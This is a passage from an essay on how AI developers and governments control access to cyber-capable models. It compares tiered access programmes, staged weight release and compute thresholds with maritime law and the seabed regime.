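Extortion, election interference and mass destruction of data are forbidden at every level. Users must normally let Anthropic keep records of what they do. Members of Project Glasswing moved to the top level without reapplying.

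By November the newest restricted model, Mythos 5.2, cost $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of the April price. Like Mythos 5 in June, it shares its underlying model with a version anyone can buy, in this case Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

### Wider tiers and later release

OpenAI chose a broader arrangement. In April it was expanding its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, while Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that about 40 organisations were getting Mythos Preview. People who verified their identity met fewer refusals. Those in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to help with more sensitive work, such as examining a compiled program for malware without its source code.

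OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that it is neither workable nor right for anyone to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", which reads like a criticism of Anthropic, though it doesn't name the company. OpenAI wanted objective tests, such as identity checks, that it could increasingly automate. But it first gave GPT-5.4-Cyber only to vetted companies, organisations and researchers, so it was also making some of these decisions centrally. Anthropic's October programme, which gives individuals an answer in two days, looks much more like OpenAI's than its April list did.

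A developer can also set tiers by time, keeping a model closed at first and publishing the weights later. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019. It published the smallest of four versions in February and the largest in November, after reporting that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Such a delay could give defenders some months with a new ability before everyone gets it. Once the weights of the full model are public, though, the developer can no longer adjust who has access to it.

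### Who chooses the defenders

By June, organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic to let them use Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Security firms used to compete through staff, data and infrastructure, but now a model company's decision about access could put one ahead of another. Axios also noted that selective access lets developers keep dangerous abilities from criminals while charging approved customers for them.

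Leicht, in *Cut Off*, worries more about countries. Officials in allied capitals found only American organisations on the first list of Glasswing partners. He expects access to narrow further because developers fear misuse and distillation, they don't have enough chips to serve everyone, and the US government will want a say in who gets it. He suspects, for instance, that the National Security Agency would like to know which flaws a new model can find before anyone repairs them, because it may be using some of those flaws itself. Countries without access could end up poorer and less safe.

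Leicht nevertheless accepts much of the case for staged access. If a model can find flaws in every major browser, the few organisations able to repair them have to do so before criminals get the same help. Starting with Apple, Google and Microsoft protects billions of people who will never use the model. Anthropic could also say that it widened access from about 50 organisations to an open application process in six months.

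That is a fair defence of the first list, but it doesn't settle who should draw up the next one. Anthropic now publishes some reasons for refusing an applicant, such as the legal environment in its country and whether it mainly serves military or intelligence customers, and these are broad enough to cover many applicants. A harmless ship has a right to pass under the law of the sea, and the coastal state has to justify stopping it, whereas an applicant to the access programmes has to satisfy the company, which may also narrow or withdraw access later if it sees a breach of its policies. In this respect the company is closer to Selden's ruler, who admitted foreigners as a favour.

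Selden would have recognised Leicht's remedy. Countries could offer American companies cheap energy and sites for data centres in return for contracts that guarantee access. If a company broke its contract, the country could cut power to its data centres. This would help countries with energy to spare, and the American companies that built there would have a reason to lobby Washington against new restrictions.

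### A boundary that moves

The territorial sea's limit of twelve nautical miles is fixed, and any captain can measure it. In April, Anthropic set its boundary at a level of ability, roughly that of Mythos Preview. In June it expected many other companies to reach that level within 6 to 12 months and warned that they might not include safeguards. The first sign came sooner, in August, when Z.ai published GLM-5.3. That model could build complete exploits by itself, one of the abilities that had made Mythos Preview seem too dangerous to release.

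The hacking abilities of Anthropic's own models also did not match their access tiers. On a test of hacking scenarios, Opus 5.5, which the company sells to the public, scored 67.6 percent with its safeguards off, while Mythos 5.1, which it reserved for vetted users, scored 61.7 percent. If the company had gone on restricting models by name, it would have put tighter limits on the model that was weaker at hacking. Its October programme instead adjusts the safeguards on both models according to the user.

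Bynkershoek would have found a moving boundary natural, since he tied his own to the reach of weapons. States could freeze it at three miles without much danger because a ship four miles out seldom caused a disaster. Freezing an AI boundary is riskier, and it would also become pointless. Ordinary models would soon fall on the restricted side of the line, and vetting their users would achieve little once open models could do the same things. If a company instead keeps raising the line to match what is freely available, defenders get a head start each time, but not a permanent zone of exclusive access.

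The value of a head start depends on how quickly people fix flaws. Anthropic wrote in June that the slow part was now checking, reporting and fixing them, rather than finding them. A hospital whose supplier takes a year to update its equipment gets little from a four-month head start.

A coastguard can turn a ship back one day and admit it the next, and a developer can similarly change who has access to a hosted model. The developer can't do this with weights that people have already downloaded, so it can maintain tiers of access only while it keeps the weights private.

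### Counting operations

Lawmakers who want a line they can measure have often chosen training compute, counted as the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumed that a general-purpose model posed "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025, and a California law of 2025 both used 10²⁶. For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

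training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. Multiplying the parameters by the tokens and then by six gives an estimate of about 3.6 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations for training, which is above the European threshold and below the American ones.

Grotius mocked Portugal's line because nobody could see it, and his complaint partly applies here. Someone who downloads a model can count its parameters but can't tell how many tokens it was trained on, so officials depend on the developer's records. Selden would have been less troubled, because he thought people could use degrees of latitude and longitude as boundaries. A legislature can likewise hold the companies under its authority to a numerical limit.

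But Selden had overlooked how hard it was to find longitude at sea, and compute thresholds have a similar defect. Compute is like latitude, which sailors could measure fairly well. Lawmakers want to know how dangerous a model is, but they have no comparable way to measure that. The relation between compute and danger also changes over time. On the estimate Kembery cites, the compute needed for a given ability halves every 8.4 months. At that rate, if a model needs 10²⁶ operations today, one with the same abilities would need only 10²⁵ in about 28 months and could fall below California's threshold. Distillation may reduce the compute needed faster.

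The European law partly allows for this, because the Commission can change the threshold and designate a dangerous model that falls below it. A compute threshold is probably most useful for deciding which models officials should test, but it is a poor guide to which models people may use.

### AI as common heritage

Nemitz's proposal to model an AI treaty on the convention could go further and treat advanced AI itself as common heritage, like the deep seabed. An international authority decides who may use the seabed and on what terms. Under similar rules, a model would probably stay closed, with the authority rather than Anthropic controlling access, even though "common heritage" sounds like an argument for open weights.

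The seabed also had no owner when Malta's ambassador, Arvid Pardo, proposed the idea to the United Nations in 1967. Nobody had made the nodules or was yet mining them at a profit. Frontier models belong to companies that spent heavily to make them, so a treaty would have to take the models away, pay for them or apply only to models that nobody has trained yet. Sharing the profits might be easier. In 2020 the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "Windfall Clause", under which AI companies would promise in advance to share enormous profits, for instance those above one percent of the world's economic output. Companies are most likely to make this promise while such profits seem remote, because they then expect to give up little.

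One of the Seabed Authority's ideas would work better for AI than it does for minerals. A company from a richer country that wants to mine has generally had to propose an area big enough for two mines, and the Authority reserves half of it for developing countries or its own mining arm. A developer that gave an international body a copy of its weights would still have the whole model. The body could then run the model for countries that have none, which would answer part of Leicht's complaint. But it would need its own chips, and every additional copy of the weights increases the risk of theft.

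Governments may not agree to require the sharing of model weights. The original convention obliged miners to share their technology with the Authority on fair commercial terms, but the United States and other industrial countries objected, and a 1994 agreement removed that duty. Governments may object more strongly to sharing weights, which are much more valuable than the plans for a mining machine.

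The Authority is also slow. The convention came into force 27 years after Pardo's speech, and by 2025 the Authority had issued about thirty contracts for exploration and none for commercial mining. If an AI body took even one year to approve an application for access to a model, people could often download another model at least as capable by then.

A smaller body could still take over the choice of who gets early access. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent organisation of companies and governments might eventually be the best place for work like Project Glasswing. Such an organisation could copy how the seabed system handles refusals. A company in a contract dispute with the Authority can go to a court, the Seabed Disputes Chamber, whereas a security team that Anthropic turns down can reapply only to Anthropic, after seven days.
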